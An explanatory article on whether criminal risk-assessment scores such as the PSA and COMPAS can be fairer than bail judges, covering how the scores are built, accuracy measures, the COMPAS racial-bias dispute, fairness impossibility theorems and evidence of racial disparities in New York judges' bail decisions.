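# Can Algorithmic Risk Assessment Be Fairer Than Human Judges? Bail, Sentencing and the Human Choices Inside the Model

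## What judges decide and what a risk score adds

Algorithmic risk assessment in the criminal courts means using a statistical formula to estimate how likely a defendant is to miss court or face a new arrest. The formula, called a risk assessment instrument, turns facts such as age and past convictions into a number, the risk score. Judges in much of the United States see such a score when they decide whether to release someone before trial, and many see one at sentencing. Supporters hope scores will make these decisions more accurate and even-handed. Critics answer that a formula fitted to old arrest and court records will repeat any unfairness in them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) note in their review, *Man and Machine*, that the research on this question is overwhelmingly American.

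### The bail decision

*The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (Desmarais, Monahan and Austin, 2021) reports that more than 10 million people a year go to jail after an arrest in the United States. No court has yet convicted them of the new charge, and a judge has to decide where each of them will wait until the case ends.

The judge's mildest option is release on recognizance, which lets the defendant go home after promising to return to court. The judge can instead set money bail, which the defendant must post to get out and can lose by not returning, or order detention, with no option to pay for release. Defendants who cannot raise the bail money are also detained. *How Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Unfairness*, an article from the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, lists among the harms of detention strain on family and work and greater pressure to plead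 guilty, whether or not the person committed the crime.

Judges usually make bail decisions in a few minutes, sometimes with very little information. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes four Utah counties where judges made the first bail decision without a hearing, so nobody spoke for the defendant or the prosecution. The judge logged into an online system and read the charges, a sworn statement of a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, and whatever criminal history the judge chose to look up.

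Under the law, the judge must mainly consider two risks, that the defendant will not return to court ("flight") and that the defendant will threaten public safety ("danger"). State rules commonly direct judges to look at the charge, criminal history, earlier missed hearings and ties to the community. All of these are clues to pretrial misconduct, which means a failure to appear or a rearrest between release and the end of the case. Most released defendants appear in court and are not rearrested. Rearrest for a violent crime is rarer still, typically 1 to 3 percent or less, according to Desmarais and colleagues.

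After a conviction, the judge has more to weigh than at bail. The judge chooses between prison and a sentence in the community, then decides how long it should last and what restrictions to impose, such as electronic tagging. *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022) describes risk scores as influencing all of these decisions. But a sentence also has to reflect what the crime deserves and what might deter others, and a judge may respond to remorse. A long sentence for a low-risk defendant may therefore reflect the gravity of the crime rather than a mistake about risk. Judges have fewer such reasons to jail a low-risk defendant before trial, so researchers comparing judges with formulas mostly study bail.

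### How people build a score

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is useful for showing how a risk assessment tool is built, because its formula is public. The foundation Arnold Ventures paid for its development. People made choices at each of the five steps in building it.

The PSA's developers chose three outcomes to predict, which modellers call labels: failure to appear, new criminal arrest and new violent criminal arrest. A missed hearing counts as a failure to appear only if the court responds to it, for instance by issuing a warrant. A citation or summons counts as a new arrest. Arrest data record what police did, so they can miss crimes and include people who committed none.

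According to *Criminal Justice Data Used to Develop the Public Safety Assessment*, the developers began with 1,515,051 past cases and kept the 746,525 in which the defendant was released at some point before the case ended. They had little choice, since nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have missed court if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

The team next chose the inputs, keeping nine of the 960 candidate factors in the datasets: age, whether the current charge is violent, and seven facts about the person's record. The *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022), issued by Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, the initiative that supports courts in using the PSA, limits staff to adult records and excludes juvenile history and anything the defendant says in an interview. The nine factors do not include race, sex, jobs or housing.

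After that came the weights. The developers appear to have used logistic regression, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report. This is a standard method that fits an equation of the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

to the past cases. Here p is the chance of the outcome, each x is a factor (1 if the defendant has a pending charge, say, and 0 if not), and each b is a weight that the computer picks so that the equation matches what happened. Raising e to the power of a weight gives an odds ratio, the number by which that factor multiplies the odds of the outcome. The PSA's points seem to be odds ratios rounded to whole numbers, so that scoring is simple addition.

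Finally, people must decide how points become categories and how categories become advice. The PSA converts points for failure to appear and for new arrest into separate scores from 1 to 6, and points for violent arrest into a flag that is either present or absent. These conversions are the same everywhere, but each jurisdiction writes its own decision-making framework, a table that matches scores to release conditions. Two counties can therefore give different advice about people with identical scores. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works* now calls the framework a Release Conditions Matrix. The judge can depart from the advice, which is called an override.

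### Scoring one defendant

This example uses an invented defendant, a 21-year-old man arrested for shoplifting while on release in an open drug case. He has one earlier misdemeanor conviction, for which he paid a fine. Eight months ago he missed a hearing, and the court issued a warrant. The point values below come from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020). A dash means that the factor does not count toward that score.

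| Factor | His record | Failure to appear | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age at arrest | 21 | – | 2 | – |
| Current violent offense | No | – | – | 0 |
| Violent offense and aged 20 or under | No | – | – | 0 |
| Pending charge | Yes | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | Yes | – | 1 | – |
| Prior felony conviction | No | – | 0 | – |
| Any prior conviction | Yes | 1 | – | 1 |
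| Prior violent convictions | None | – | 0 | 0 |
| Missed court in past two years | Once | 2 | 1 | – |
| Missed court longer ago | No | 0 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | No | – | 0 | – |
| Total points | | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Reported result | | 4 out of 6 | 5 out of 6 | No flag |

(The table has eleven rows of factors because two of them combine answers already given.)

Small changes in the facts would change his scores considerably. The open drug case adds three of his seven points for new arrest, although no court has found him guilty in it. If the prosecutor had dropped that case a week before the shoplifting, the defendant would have four points and a score of 3 instead of 5. If he were 23 and the drug case were still open, he would score 4. If the new charge were assault, he would receive the violence flag, but his scores for failure to appear and new arrest would not change,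 because the current charge is not used to calculate them. The form does not record why he missed the hearing.

A score of 5 is a position on a scale, not a percentage, so researchers have to follow people with each score to learn how often they miss court or are arrested again. Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025) did this for 10,872 felony cases in New Mexico in *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*. Among defendants with the lowest failure-to-appear score, 90 percent came to court, compared with 48.5 percent of those with the highest. The share who stayed free of new arrests or charges fell from 92 percent at the lowest new-arrest score to about 60 percent at the highest. The team had to drop four of six districts because of poor jail records, so these figures may not hold for the whole state. The spread was wider in New Jersey, where 9 percent of people with the lowest new-arrest score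 picked up a new charge, compared with 53 percent of those with the highest, according to state court figures in Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Research*.

So the scores do separate higher-risk groups from lower-risk ones, but they leave much uncertainty about any one person. If New Mexico jailed everyone with the top new-arrest score, it would hold roughly three people who would not have been rearrested for every two who would. The violence flag is a weaker predictor. In Harris County, Texas, 10.2 percent of flagged defendants had a new violent arrest, against 3.6 percent of the rest, so about nine in ten flagged people had none.

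### Checklists, mostly

Most of the algorithms in use add up points. They are weighted checklists like the PSA, built with old statistical methods. Even COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) seems to work this way. Equivant, formerly Northpointe, sells COMPAS and discloses little about how it works, but outside attempts to reconstruct it suggest a simple weighted sum. COMPAS is at the centre of the best-known dispute over racial bias in risk scores. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, and concluded that they were unfair to Black defendants; several researchers have since disputed the analysis.

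Dyevre and Shahvaroughi looked for courts or parole boards using advanced machine learning, in which a computer searches for complicated patterns in data on its own. They found one, the Pennsylvania parole board, whose method, a random forest, combines many decision trees. They plausibly suggest that such use is rare because machine learning gains most from rich data such as images or text, while a risk instrument usually has a handful of facts about age and criminal record, and because tests of whether complex models predict crime better have given mixed results. Complex models are also harder to explain in court.

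### Counting the errors

Suppose a court releases 1,000 defendants and 200 of them have a new arrest. A score flags 300 of the 1,000 as high risk, and 120 of those 300 turn out to be among the 200. The four possible results form what statisticians call a confusion matrix:

| | New arrest | No new arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 120 true positives | 180 false positives |
| Not flagged | 80 false negatives | 620 true negatives |

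The false positive rate is the share of people with no new arrest whom the score flagged (180 of 800, or 22.5 percent). The false negative rate is the share of people with a new arrest whom the score did not flag (80 of 200, or 40 percent). Accuracy, the proportion of correct predictions, is 74 percent. But accuracy is a poor guide when the outcome is uncommon. In this example, a rule that flagged nobody would be right 80 percent of the time.

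Lowering the cut-off reduces false negatives but increases false positives. If the court flags 500 people and catches 160 of the 200, the false negative rate halves to 20 percent and the false positive rate rises to 42.5 percent. Which cut-off is better depends on how many needless detentions one is willing to accept to prevent an arrest, a judgment that can't be derived from statistics.

Researchers therefore like a measure that does not depend on any single cut-off, the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen person who went on to reoffend has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A three-level score with the two cut-offs just described has an AUC of 0.725.

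Real instruments do about that well or somewhat worse. *Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 11 studies of six pretrial instruments, including the PSA and COMPAS, and found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. For sentencing, Fazel and colleagues found AUCs from 0.57 to 0.75 in independent studies with more than 500 people. The ranges overlap heavily, but Desmarais and colleagues call their results "good to excellent" while Fazel and colleagues call performance "poor to moderate", partly because of convention. Under the field's common labels, listed in the R Street Institute's *Tools for Safe and Smart Bail System Changes*, an AUC from 0.64 to 0.70 is good and 0.71 is excellent. The numbers are clearer than the labels. At 0.64, the score puts the pair in the wrong order about 36 times in 100.

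The AUC also doesn't show whether the risk estimates themselves are accurate. If an instrument doubled everyone's estimated risk, neither the ranking nor the AUC would change, though every estimate would be wrong. Detecting this requires a calibration test, which checks whether, for example, about 30 percent of people given a 30 percent risk have the event. Only two of the 36 studies that Fazel and colleagues collected reported one. Both concerned the Static-99, an instrument for sexual offending, and in the larger study it predicted 1.9 times as many reoffenders as there were. Fazel and colleagues also judged 14 of the 16 large independent studies to be at high risk of bias, and found that small studies and those co-authored by the instrument's developers tended to overstate performance.

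The pretrial review found that instruments predicted about equally well across racial groups where the studies allowed a check, though in three comparisons they performed notably worse for defendants of color. A score with similar AUCs across groups can still be unfair, because an instrument can rank defendants equally well within each group and still produce more false positives in one, and because the usual measures of fairness conflict with one another.

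### How widely courts use scores

The best current adoption figures cover only the PSA. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Implementing the PSA* lists four states that have adopted it statewide (Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah) and 148 counties and cities in 24 other states. Three of those counties, in California, North Carolina and South Dakota, joined in 2026. The list is the sponsor's own and doesn't show how much judges rely on the scores.

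Counts that include other instruments are older. Two-thirds of the counties that responded to the Pretrial Justice Institute's *Scan of Pretrial Practices* (2019) used a pretrial risk assessment instrument. The institute had supported these instruments, but a year later it called for abolishing all of them. For sentencing, the American Constitution Society (2018) counted at least 28 states that used risk assessment statewide.

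### Three separate questions

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate three questions that people often conflate when arguing about these instruments: whether a score predicts the outcome, whether it predicts better than a judge, and whether judges decide better when they have it. The AUCs above concern only the first question. They show that the common instruments predict better than chance, but a judge might predict better than the instruments do.

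Judges and risk scores are harder to compare because they use different information. A score is based only on recorded facts, while a judge also has information that no database holds, such as a detail in the officer's statement. Some of this extra information is useful, and some is noise, such as a defendant's manner on a bad day. Researchers have to measure whether it helps or hurts the judge's decisions.

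Even a risk score that predicts more accurately than judges may not improve their decisions. Judges can override it when it is right, follow it when it is wrong, or ignore it.

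## What it means for one decision-maker to be fairer than another

Whether a risk score is fairer than a judge depends on what researchers measure. They could compare how many Black and white defendants the score and the judge would each detain, how many of those detentions would be needless, or how often the predictions about each group come true. These measures can lead to opposite conclusions. In the dispute over COMPAS, ProPublica found racial bias and the company behind the scores found equal treatment, mainly because they used different measures.

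### Ways to measure fairness

The simplest test is whether a decision-maker detains the same share of each group, which statisticians call statistical parity. It is easy to check because it requires no data on what defendants did after release, but it ignores risk. Suppose 50 percent of one group and 30 percent of another would miss court or be arrested again if released. A judge who could see the future and jailed exactly those people would fail the test. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, sets statistical parity aside as hard to justify for predicting reoffending. She thinks it suits hiring or admissions better, where an institution may want or be legally required to accept equal proportions of each group.

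Calibration within groups means that a given score corresponds to the same risk in every group. If 30 percent of white defendants with a certain score are arrested again, about 30 percent of Black defendants with that score should be too. A judge then has no reason to read the score differently for defendants of different races. The strict version also requires the score to be a probability that matches the actual rate. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10 and are not percentages, so they can meet only the looser version.

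Predictive parity is similar to calibration but applies to everyone above a cut-off. It requires that, among people flagged as high risk, the same share of each group go on to have the predicted event. That share is the positive predictive value (PPV). In the earlier example of 1,000 released defendants, the score flagged 300 people and 120 of them had a new arrest, so the PPV was 40 percent.

The equal error rates standard compares people with the same outcome, rather than people with the same score. It requires each group to have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. At bail, a false positive is a person jailed needlessly, and a false negative is a released person who then misses court or is arrested again.

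Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, combine the two kinds of error into one number, the unwarranted disparity. They compare white and Black defendants with the same misconduct potential, meaning that both would commit pretrial misconduct if released or that neither would. Let Δ₀ be the white release rate minus the Black release rate among defendants who would not commit misconduct, and let Δ₁ be the same gap among defendants who would. Let μ be the share of all defendants, of both races together, who would commit misconduct. The unwarranted disparity is

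Δ = (1 − μ)Δ₀ + μΔ₁

A hypothetical judge releases 90 percent of the white defendants and 80 percent of the Black defendants who would not commit misconduct if released. Among those who would, she releases 60 percent of the white defendants and 55 percent of the Black defendants. If 30 percent of all defendants would commit misconduct, the unwarranted disparity is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 5, or 8.5 percentage points. A positive number means the judge's decisions disadvantage Black defendants.

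If error rates are equal across races, the unwarranted disparity is zero, since Δ₀ is the Black false positive rate minus the white one and Δ₁ is the white false negative rate minus the Black one. The disparity can also be zero when error rates differ. A judge who jailed too many harmless Black defendants and released too many dangerous Black defendants could score zero, because the two gaps would cancel out. Both parts are therefore worth examining along with the total.

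The measure follows the American legal doctrine of disparate impact, under which a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects, whatever its author intended. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high school diploma for promotion. The requirement kept out most Black employees and had little to do with how well people did the job. Arnold and colleagues treat pretrial misconduct as the equivalent of job performance, because preventing it is the bail judge's legal reason for detaining anyone.

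Arnold and colleagues deliberately avoid comparing Black and white defendants with the same charge and criminal record. If a judge gives too much weight to old convictions, and Black defendants have more of them, this comparison hides the harm. Comparing raw release rates has a different fault, because it counts any real difference in risk as discrimination. Arnold and colleagues estimate that unwarranted disparity accounts for about two-thirds of the raw gap in New York City.

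Misconduct potential may reflect unfairness elsewhere, such as heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods or discrimination in housing and jobs. The formula does not correct for this unfairness, so a judge with an unwarranted disparity of zero could still be part of an unfair system.

### The COMPAS dispute

*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), the ProPublica article that started the argument, opens with two petty thefts in Florida. An 18-year-old Black woman and a friend picked up a child's bicycle and scooter, together worth $80, and dropped them when a woman ran after them. A 41-year-old white man who had already served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery shoplifted tools worth $86.35. COMPAS rated the 18-year-old's risk of reoffending 8 out of 10 and the man's 3. Two years later, she had no new charges, and he was serving an eight-year sentence for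 stealing electronics from a warehouse.

Two cases can't establish a pattern, so the reporters obtained the scores of all 18,610 people Broward County assessed in 2013 and 2014. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how they kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial and searched court records for later arrests, matching people by name and date of birth. In a random check of 400 cases, about 4 percent of the matches were wrong. The reporters counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, but left out traffic tickets and arrests for missing court.

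The reporters calculated error rates for the 7,214 people they could follow for two years. They treated a score of 5 or more, covering the "medium" and "high" categories, as a prediction of reoffending. The results for Black and white defendants were as follows.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Had a new arrest (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
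| Scored medium or high | 59% | 35% |
| Of those with no new arrest, scored medium or high (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Of those with a new arrest, scored low (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Of those scored medium or high, had a new arrest (PPV) | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. Among those who were rearrested, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have a low score. ProPublica also compared people of the same age and sex with similar records and the same later behaviour, and reported that Black defendants were still 45 percent more likely to get a medium or high score. COMPAS has no question about race, but it includes questions about employment, housing and crime among friends and family, and the answers to questions like these may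 explain the remaining gap.

Northpointe, as the company was then called, replied that ProPublica had used the wrong measure. ProPublica's own published figures showed that among people with a medium or high score, similar shares of each race were arrested again (63 and 59 percent), so the scores predicted about equally well for both. Northpointe's measure suits a judge, who sees the score and has to decide without knowing what the defendant will do. A defendant who would have stayed out of trouble would want to know the chance of getting a medium or high score anyway, which is what ProPublica measured.

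Chouldechova then checked both claims on the same data. She found that COMPAS was roughly calibrated by race and met predictive parity at any cut-off of 4 or above, but that its error rates were unequal across the range of cut-offs. The gap remained at a cut-off of 7, which some critics had said would be better than ProPublica's lower one. When ProPublica counted only "high" scores as predictions of reoffending, Black defendants with no new arrest were three times as likely as white ones to have such a score.

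In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) reanalysed this dataset with methods designed to separate cause from correlation and concluded that models like COMPAS add to the racial bias already in the data. They also argue that rearrest is a biased measure of reoffending, which would affect every percentage in the table, including those Northpointe relied on.

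### Why no score could satisfy both sides

Chouldechova showed with a short piece of algebra that Northpointe could not have adjusted COMPAS to make both measures come out equal.

Take a group of N people and let p be its base rate, so that pN people will have the event and (1 − p)N will not. The score catches all of the first set except the false negatives, which gives pN(1 − FNR) true positives, where FNR is the false negative rate. The PPV is the share of flagged people who are true positives, so for every true positive there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives. Multiplying gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the (1 − p)N people who will not have the event gives the false positive rate, FPR:

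FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

This equation holds for any method of sorting people into two categories. If two groups have the same PPV and the same false negative rate, the last two factors are the same for both. The first factor increases with the base rate, so the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate.

Suppose a score has a PPV of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.4 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 50 percent in group A and 30 percent in group B.

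| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will have the event | 500 | 300 |
| Event, flagged | 300 | 180 |
| Event, not flagged | 200 | 120 |
| No event, flagged | 200 | 120 |
| No event, not flagged | 300 | 580 |
| False positive rate | 200 of 500 = 40% | 120 of 700 = 17% |

In both groups, 60 percent of flags are correct and the score misses 40 percent of future events. Yet harmless people are more than twice as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B.

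A court could close this gap in false positive rates, but doing so would create another gap between the groups. It could flag fewer people in group A until that group's false positive rate was also 17 percent. If the PPV stayed at 0.6, the score would then miss about 371 of the group's 500 future events instead of 200. Alternatively, the court could raise group B's false positive rate to 40 percent by flagging another 160 harmless people. That would help nobody in group A, and only 39 percent of flags in group B would be correct.

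Better prediction helps more. If the PPV rose to 0.9 and the false negative rate fell to 0.1 in both groups, the false positive rates would be 10 and 4 percent, and the gap would shrink from 23 percentage points to 6. Existing risk scores are far less accurate than that.

The same equation shows that the difference in base rates was enough to produce most of the COMPAS gap in false positive rates, which were 23 percent for white defendants and 45 percent for Black defendants. If white defendants had kept their base rate of 39 percent but had the PPV and false negative rate of Black defendants, their false positive rate would have been about 27 percent. The calculation does not establish whether the base rates were themselves a fair measure.

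Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores that are probabilities, with no cut-off. They considered three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated within each group, in the strict sense.
- People who will have the event get the same average score in both groups.
- People who will not have the event get the same average score in both groups.

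A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. The reason is fairly simple. Call the average score y among people who will have the event and x among people who will not. The average for the whole group is then py + (1 − p)x. Calibration requires this to equal p, which rearranges to

(1 − p)x = p(1 − y)

If x and y are the same in both groups but p is different, the equation can hold for both only when x is 0 and y is 1. This requires perfect prediction, with a score of 1 for everyone who will have the event and 0 for everyone else. If the base rates are equal, a court can meet all three conditions by giving everybody the same score, though that score would be useless for telling people apart.

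Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if it predicts nearly perfectly or the groups have nearly equal base rates. In *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, Nielsen and Stewart (2024) propose a weaker condition than calibration, called Spanning, which can hold alongside equal error rates even outside those special cases.

### Judges face the same constraint

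The same arithmetic applies to judges. A judge who jailed the 500 people flagged in group A and the 300 flagged in group B would also have false positive rates of 40 and 17 percent. Kleinberg and colleagues state that their theorem applies equally to a system of human decision-makers. The fact that risk scores cannot satisfy every definition of fairness is therefore no defence of judges.

The judge in this example would also have an unwarranted disparity. She releases 50 percent of group A and 70 percent of group B, a raw gap of 20 percentage points. The gap is about 23 points among people who would not commit misconduct and zero among people who would. Since 60 percent of the 2,000 people would not commit misconduct, the unwarranted disparity is 0.6 × 23, or about 14 points. The judge could produce this result without disliking group A. Economists call it statistical discrimination when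 a decision-maker acts on accurate predictions but treats groups differently because their average risk, or the quality of the information about them, differs.

A judge's errors are harder to measure than an algorithm's. ProPublica could count COMPAS's errors because each person had a risk score on file. A judge usually records only a decision, so nobody can check directly whether the judge's private estimates are calibrated. Researchers also have to estimate a judge's false positive rate, because they can't observe whether the people the judge jailed would have been arrested again if released. They can calculate a score's false positive rate directly for people who were free long enough to be arrested again.

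A sound comparison needs the same defendants and the same measure for both decision-makers. It should also hold the number of detentions constant, because a stricter decision-maker will usually have more false positives in every group. ProPublica calculated error rates only for COMPAS. Its figures show that the score's errors were unevenly distributed across groups, but not whether the errors of Broward County's judges would have been more even without the score.

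### Which measure matters

Since no decision-maker can satisfy every measure in ordinary conditions, philosophers and lawyers have asked which ones fairness requires. Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that predictive parity is about what to believe, whereas fairness is usually about how to treat people. A juror who is 75 percent sure that John punched Bill should find John liable if Bill is suing him for damages, but should acquit him in a criminal trial. The juror's belief is the same in both trials, but the right decision differs because convicting an innocent person is a much worse mistake than wrongly making someone pay damages.

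Hellman therefore looks at the ratio between the two kinds of error. In Broward County, the false positive rate was about 1.6 times the false negative rate for Black defendants and about 0.5 times for white defendants. This difference looks as if someone had decided that wrongly labelling a Black defendant high risk mattered less than wrongly labelling a white one. Hellman treats it as a reason to suspect unfairness, not as proof, because the ratio also depends on base rates. The example of groups A and B shows this dependence, since the ratio is 1 in group A and 0.43 in group B even though both have the same PPV and false negative rate. When a ratio looks suspicious, she would check whether the data are biased or whether the score compounds an earlier injustice. She thinks the best remedy is usually a more accurate score.

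Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, goes further and argues that unequal error rates need not involve any unfairness. He imagines people who are each given a random coin, labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and then randomly sent to one of two rooms. A predictor reads each label and predicts heads if the chance is above one half. Nobody could predict better, and the predictor ignores which room a person is in.

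In room A, 12 people have coins with a 75 percent chance of heads and 8 have coins with a 12.5 percent chance. In room B, 10 people have 60 percent coins and 10 have 40 percent coins. If the coins land heads at exactly these rates, 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal. If we predict heads for everyone whose coin has a chance above 50 percent, the false positive rate is 30 percent in room A and 40 percent in room B, the false negative rate is 10 percent in A and 40 percent in B, and the PPV is 75 percent in A and 60 percent in B. These rates differ because the chances in room B are closer to 50 percent, which makes the outcomes there harder to predict.

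Hedden checks 11 proposed measures and finds that this predictor violates all of them except calibration within groups. He concludes that none of the other ten is necessary for fairness. The predictor would also fail on unwarranted disparity, which is not on his list. If a prediction of "heads" meant detention, the rule would jail 12 people in room A and 10 in room B, a disparity of 10 percentage points between rooms with equal base rates.

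The obvious objection is that race, unlike a randomly assigned room, has a history of oppression behind it and affects both how people behave and what ends up in their records. Hedden accepts this, but replies that a single fair case is enough to show that a measure is not *necessary* for fairness. His reply leaves open whether the measure matters in a courtroom. One response, summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, argues that his conclusion does not carry over to most automated decision systems in use today, and that some of the measures he rejects may be necessary for those systems.

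Calibration is also difficult because everyone belongs to many groups at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes an argument by the philosopher Lily Hu that only a perfect predictor could be calibrated for all of them. COMPAS, for example, was roughly calibrated by race, but ProPublica found that 47.5 percent of women rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2 percent of men. A judge who read "high risk" the same way for both would overestimate how likely the women were to reoffend.

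Hellman and Hedden disagree less than they first appear to. Hedden mainly discusses predictions, and he says a fair prediction can still lead to an unfair decision. He suggests that courts might sometimes respond by using different cut-offs for different groups. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, also rejects equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness, but thinks the harm from errors should count equally for everyone. If a needless night in jail does more harm to people in one group, that could justify a higher cut-off for them.

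Fairness also depends on what happens to people with high scores. A false positive is a serious harm if it leads to jail, but may be a benefit if it leads to help with housing or treatment. For bail, it makes sense to use calibration to check whether a score gives judges sound information, and error rates or unwarranted disparity to assess what happens to defendants. A gap in error rates then needs explaining, since it may come from prejudice, poor data or a difference in base rates.

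### Treating like cases alike

All of these measures compare groups, so they can miss unfairness between individuals. A judge who decided every case by tossing a coin would detain half of each racial group, with false positive and false negative rates of 50 percent for each. Her unwarranted disparity would be zero, but she could detain one person and release another with an identical record and charges.

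Consistency, which computer scientists call individual fairness, is a separate standard. It requires that similar people receive similar treatment. A fixed formula easily meets part of this standard, because the same answers always produce the same score. Judges can fall short by disagreeing with one another or by deciding similar cases differently on different days.

A formula can also be consistently unfair, and people may disagree about which cases are alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the principle of treating like cases alike does not settle the COMPAS dispute, since each side can claim it. Northpointe considers people alike if they have the same score, while ProPublica considers them alike if they behave the same way afterwards. The Public Safety Assessment treats two defendants as alike if they match on its nine factors, even if one missed a hearing because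 he was in hospital and the other because he had left the state. A judge who asks why they missed court may have a good reason to treat them differently.

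## How accurate and even-handed people are without a score

The fullest evidence on how judges decide comes from New York City, where Arnold and colleagues studied 595,186 bail cases heard by 268 judges between November 2008 and November 2013. Along with the charges and the criminal record, the judges typically received a release recommendation based on a local nonprofit's six-item checklist. They therefore had some input from a formula, but they had wide discretion over how to use it.

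The judges released 76.7 percent of white defendants and 69.5 percent of Black defendants. Among those released, 26.6 percent of white defendants and 33.2 percent of Black defendants missed court or were arrested again. These figures can't show whether the judges treated equally risky defendants equally, because nobody knows what the detained defendants would have done if released.

### Estimating the risk of people in jail

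Arnold and colleagues avoided this problem by using the way the city assigned judges. Judges rotated through day and night shifts, and defendants went before whichever judge was on duty shortly after their arrest. Police and lawyers could hardly predict who that would be, so strict and lenient judges in the same courtroom and period saw much the same mix of defendants.

The researchers calculated each judge's release rate and the rate of pretrial misconduct among those released, separately for white and Black defendants. Lenient judges tended to have higher misconduct rates because they released riskier people. If a judge released everyone, the misconduct rate would equal the average risk of all defendants, because everyone's conduct would be observed. No judge did this, but some came fairly close. The researchers plotted misconduct rates against release rates, fitted a curve through the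 points and extended it to a release rate of 100 percent. Their preferred curve gives an average risk of 34.6 percent for white defendants and 43.6 percent for Black defendants.

Those two averages are enough to fill in the rest. Among people who would not commit misconduct, the release rate is

release rate × (1 − misconduct rate among the released) / (1 − average risk)

For white defendants across the city, this is 0.767 × 0.734 / 0.654, or 86 percent. The same reasoning gives the other figures.

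| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Released, of those who would not commit misconduct | 86% | 82% |
| Released, of those who would | 59% | 53% |
| Would have committed misconduct, of those detained | 61% | 67% |

Weighting the first two gaps by the share of defendants in each row gives an unwarranted disparity of 4.7 percentage points, out of a raw gap of 7.2. Arnold and colleagues calculated it judge by judge, adjusting for courtroom and time, and got 4.2 points out of 6.8, or 62 percent, which they round to two-thirds. Differences in risk account for the rest of the gap.

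The judges' errors follow the same pattern as COMPAS's, but the gap is much smaller. Black defendants who would have stayed out of trouble were more likely to be in jail (18 percent against 14), but decisions to detain Black defendants were correct slightly more often. The judges might seem too lenient toward Black defendants if they were checked only by predictive parity, the measure Northpointe preferred.

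As rough estimates from the table, judges were right in about 69 percent of cases, meaning that they detained someone who would have committed misconduct or released someone who would not have, and releasing everybody would have been right in 61 percent.

These estimates depend on extending the curve correctly. If white risk is 34.6 percent, Black risk would have to be 51.6 percent for the unwarranted disparity to disappear. That gap of 17 points is nearly twice the estimated gap in risk. Fitting a straight line instead produces a larger disparity, 5.4 points. The result changes little when only missed court dates count as misconduct, which matters because New York law required judges to consider only that risk. When the researchers allowed each judge's behaviour to change over time, the estimates stayed similar but became too imprecise to rule out zero disparity. If police are quicker to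 rearrest Black defendants for the same conduct, the method overstates Black risk and probably understates the disparity.

Arnold and colleagues estimate that 87 percent of the city's judges released white defendants more often than equally risky Black defendants. The disparity was larger among stricter judges and those with a smaller share of Black defendants in their caseloads, and smaller among new appointees. Judges with a large disparity in the first half of their cases also tended to have one in the second half. To close the gap, judges would have had to release about 2,609 more Black defendants a year, or detain that many more white defendants.

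### Bias and statistical discrimination

A judge could produce this disparity by holding Black defendants to a stricter standard, or by applying the same standard to groups that differ in average risk. To separate these explanations, Arnold and colleagues built a model in which each judge forms an imperfect impression of a defendant's risk, turns it into a probability, and releases the person if the probability is below some limit.

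In this model, a judge is racially biased if they apply a lower limit to Black defendants. A judge who cares less about Black defendants' freedom looks the same in the data as one who wrongly believes they are more dangerous, so "bias" covers both. In statistical discrimination, the judge applies the same limit to both groups and makes accurate estimates.

The researchers found both. Among defendants whom judges were only just willing to release, white defendants had a 65.1 percent chance of misconduct and Black defendants had a 57.6 percent chance. So judges accepted more risk from white defendants, although the margin of error on that difference is wide. In this model, average risk was also 5 points higher among Black defendants, and judges' impressions of them were about 30 percent less precise.

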